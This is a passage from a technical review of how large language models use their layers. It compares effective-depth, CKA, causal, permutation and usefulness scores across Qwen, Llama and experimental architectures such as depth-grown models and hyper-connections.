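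In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) quantify these observations. They define effective depth as the layer where a model switches from building features to refining its prediction, and they locate it in three ways. The first is to find where the cosine between update and state turns positive. The other two use the logit lens to find where the divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap with the final prediction's top five tokens first exceeds 0.3.

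The table gives effective depth as a fraction of all layers for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K.

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halves | Overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

By the cosine criterion, the fraction of layers before the switch hardly depends on model size, so a deeper model has more layers after it. Hu and colleagues also found no consistent increase in this fraction in models trained to write long chains of reasoning, or as tasks got harder, from HellaSwag to competition mathematics. They conclude that all these kinds of model underuse their depth.

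The columns disagree, which weakens this conclusion. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the overlap criterion leaves one layer for refinement, while the cosine criterion leaves seven. The results can also be erratic. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the divergence criterion gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on competition problems and layer 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are unstable.

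Csordás and colleagues approached the question of difficulty with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on future tokens:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score would be higher on hard problems if the model relied more on late layers to solve them. It did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

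### How similar the states would be anyway

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* uses the same term for something quite different. Its effective depth is a summary of the whole CKA heatmap and simplifies to one divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{l,m}\mathrm{CKA}(H_l,H_m)}$$

The result would be 1 if all $L$ layers arranged the texts identically, and $L$ if no two layers had anything in common. The measured values are only about 1.5 for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.3 for the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B.

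A model can have an effective depth below 2 even if every layer does something new, so the low scores don't show that these models use only one or two layers. Suppose every layer adds an equally large update that is unrelated to all the others. The states after layers $l$ and $m$, with $l$ the earlier, then have a CKA of $l/m$, because the later state still contains everything in the earlier one. The average over all pairs is $(L+1)/2L$, so the effective depth is $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2 and is 1.94 for 32 layers.

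The useful measurement is how far a model falls below this reference. Fifteen of the sixteen models tested fell below it, by 20% to 44%. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below it after corrections for extreme activations. The gap came largely from correlations between the updates, not from unequal update sizes. Correlated updates could mean that layers repeat one another's work, but we would also expect them if many layers nudged a prediction in the same direction.

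Models with random weights had effective depths of the same order as those of trained models. In OLMo-2-7B, the ratio of effective depth to the number of layers was 0.037 after training and 0.036 with random weights. Among five Qwen3.5 models, the ratio fell as MMLU scores rose, so a lower ratio is not a sign of a worse model, although these models also differed in size and depth.

### Causal, permutation and usefulness scores

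*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to score how well a whole model uses its layers.

- The **causal score** averages $C(s,l)$ over pairs of layers and divides the result by the square root of the number of layers.
- The **permutation score** is the average relative change in loss when two layers trade places. A low score means that layers are interchangeable.
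- The **usefulness score** replaces each layer in turn with the linear map that best imitates it. The score is the share of layers for which this raises the loss by more than 10%.

In models of 12 to 32 layers with the same width, all three scores fell as the number of layers increased. Usefulness fell from 0.75 to 0.53. The added layers were less useful on average but still helped, as perplexity improved from 13.72 to 13.47. Multiplying usefulness by the number of layers gives 9 useful layers in the 12-layer model and about 17 in the 32-layer model. (The paper's own count is slightly different, rising from 12 to 18.)

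The way the scores are defined makes the decline look larger than it is. Dividing by the square root of the depth would lower the causal score by 39% between 12 and 32 layers even if every pairwise effect stayed the same. The usefulness score counts only nonlinear changes, so a layer that makes an essential linear change scores zero. Its threshold, a 10% rise in loss, is also high. In the 32-layer model, that rise would take perplexity from 13.5 to 17.5, so a layer whose replacement raised perplexity to 17 would count as not useful.

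#### Sparsity

Muhtar and colleagues then tested whether sparsity helps late layers by slowing the growth of variance. They use "sparsity" for anything that reduces how many weights, tokens or components interact. The table compares pairs of models from their experiments. The dense versions have 16 layers.

| Change | Perplexity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay raised from 0 to 0.1 | 15.63 to 14.83 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
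| Training texts lengthened from 256 to 2,048 tokens | 18.51 to 14.51 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Attention heads share one set of keys and values | 14.52 to 14.47 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| Each token uses 8 of 64 feed-forward "experts" | 14.52 to 13.82 | 0.81 to 0.94 |

Variance fell in every case. One layer out of 16 is worth 0.06, so the improvements amount to one or two layers each.

A weight decay of 3.0 reduced variance further but ruined the model, with a perplexity of 773, so lower variance alone is not enough. Moderate weight decay did help in this experiment, where raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the causal score from 0.25 to 0.31. This complicates the suggestion by Csordás and colleagues that weight decay holds late layers back by stopping their weights from growing.

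### Models that rely more on their late layers

Training the same design differently would not help if pre-norm were the whole explanation. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested models that start shallow and gain layers during training. At intervals, they copied a block of layers from the middle of the model and inserted the copy there. The original and the copy can then diverge as training continues. The largest models had 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers.

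The grown models had nearly the same loss as an ordinary model but used their late layers more. On one reasoning task, Kapl and colleagues used a tuned lens to read an answer after every layer. The ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models improved up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt performance more in the grown models. On mathematical word problems, the model grown with the better method scored 18.6%, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model.

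In the same study, LayerNorm Scaling did not improve depth use. The scaled model had a lower depth score than the ordinary one, and its predictions settled earlier. It did better on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks (44.4% against 34.8%) but worse on word problems (11.0% against 13.8%). A model can therefore improve on some tasks without relying more on its late layers.

#### Different residual connections

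*DEPTHBENCH* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs at a fixed size of about 400 million parameters. It varied the shape from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones and tuned the learning rate for each design. The table shows the results for pre-norm, for hyper-connections, which use several parallel streams, and for the full version of Attention Residuals, which lets every layer draw directly on earlier outputs.

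| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Causal scores above 0.45 | Permutation scores above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |

The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models. There are 276 such pairs, so about 3 show a strong causal effect in the pre-norm model and about 44 in the model with full Attention Residuals. Models with LayerNorm Scaling or the other changes to normalisation showed few strong effects and gained little or nothing from a deeper, narrower shape.

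The causal scores are not strictly comparable across designs. Under pre-norm, the difference between neighbouring states is exactly what the layer added. With Attention Residuals, the state is a new mixture of earlier outputs at each depth, so the difference also includes the change in that mixture. The permutation scores depend only on the loss and show a similar contrast.

Layers can depend strongly on one another without each being indispensable. When Wang and colleagues removed single layers, the model with hyper-connections behaved much like the pre-norm one. Both were badly damaged by losing the first layer but only modestly by losing most later ones. A ranking based on single removals would not have shown the difference between the two designs.

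The pre-norm loss rises with depth in this benchmark because each added layer makes the model narrower. Depth still helps when it doesn't reduce width, as Muhtar and colleagues showed with fixed-width models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models of up to 512 layers and found that pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

### Waste, refinement or architecture

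Csordás and colleagues describe the use of the second half as seemingly wasteful. Only the few most likely tokens matter for most practical tasks, yet about half of the layers go into matching the whole distribution more closely. They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and a linear map can miss new computations that occupy a small part of the state.

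But the training loss rewards matching the distribution, and small improvements can matter a great deal when a model writes a long answer. In *ShortGPT*, removing late layers with low BI barely changed Llama-2-7B's MMLU score but ruined its performance on GSM8K. Csordás and colleagues also found that, across 132 base models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks even after accounting for width.

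The architecture explains much of why the scores are low, since hidden states grow and resemble one another even in untrained pre-norm models. But the architecture doesn't determine what the small updates do, because the grown models had the same basic design and used their late layers more.

Whether the late layers are wasteful depends on what else the same resources could achieve. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a 32-layer model with hyper-connections had a lower loss than the best pre-norm model of about the same size, so pre-norm leaves some capacity unused. But deeper models need more memory and computing time, and hyper-connections took the most processor time of the designs compared.

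The training objective may also influence how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic questions with answers. Models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers than models trained to predict the questions too, whose wording and numbers are largely unpredictable. The researchers suggest that modelling this uncertainty takes up capacity that could help solve the problem. The evidence comes from four examples, and restricting the loss to the answers had no such effect when they fine-tuned an existing Llama model.
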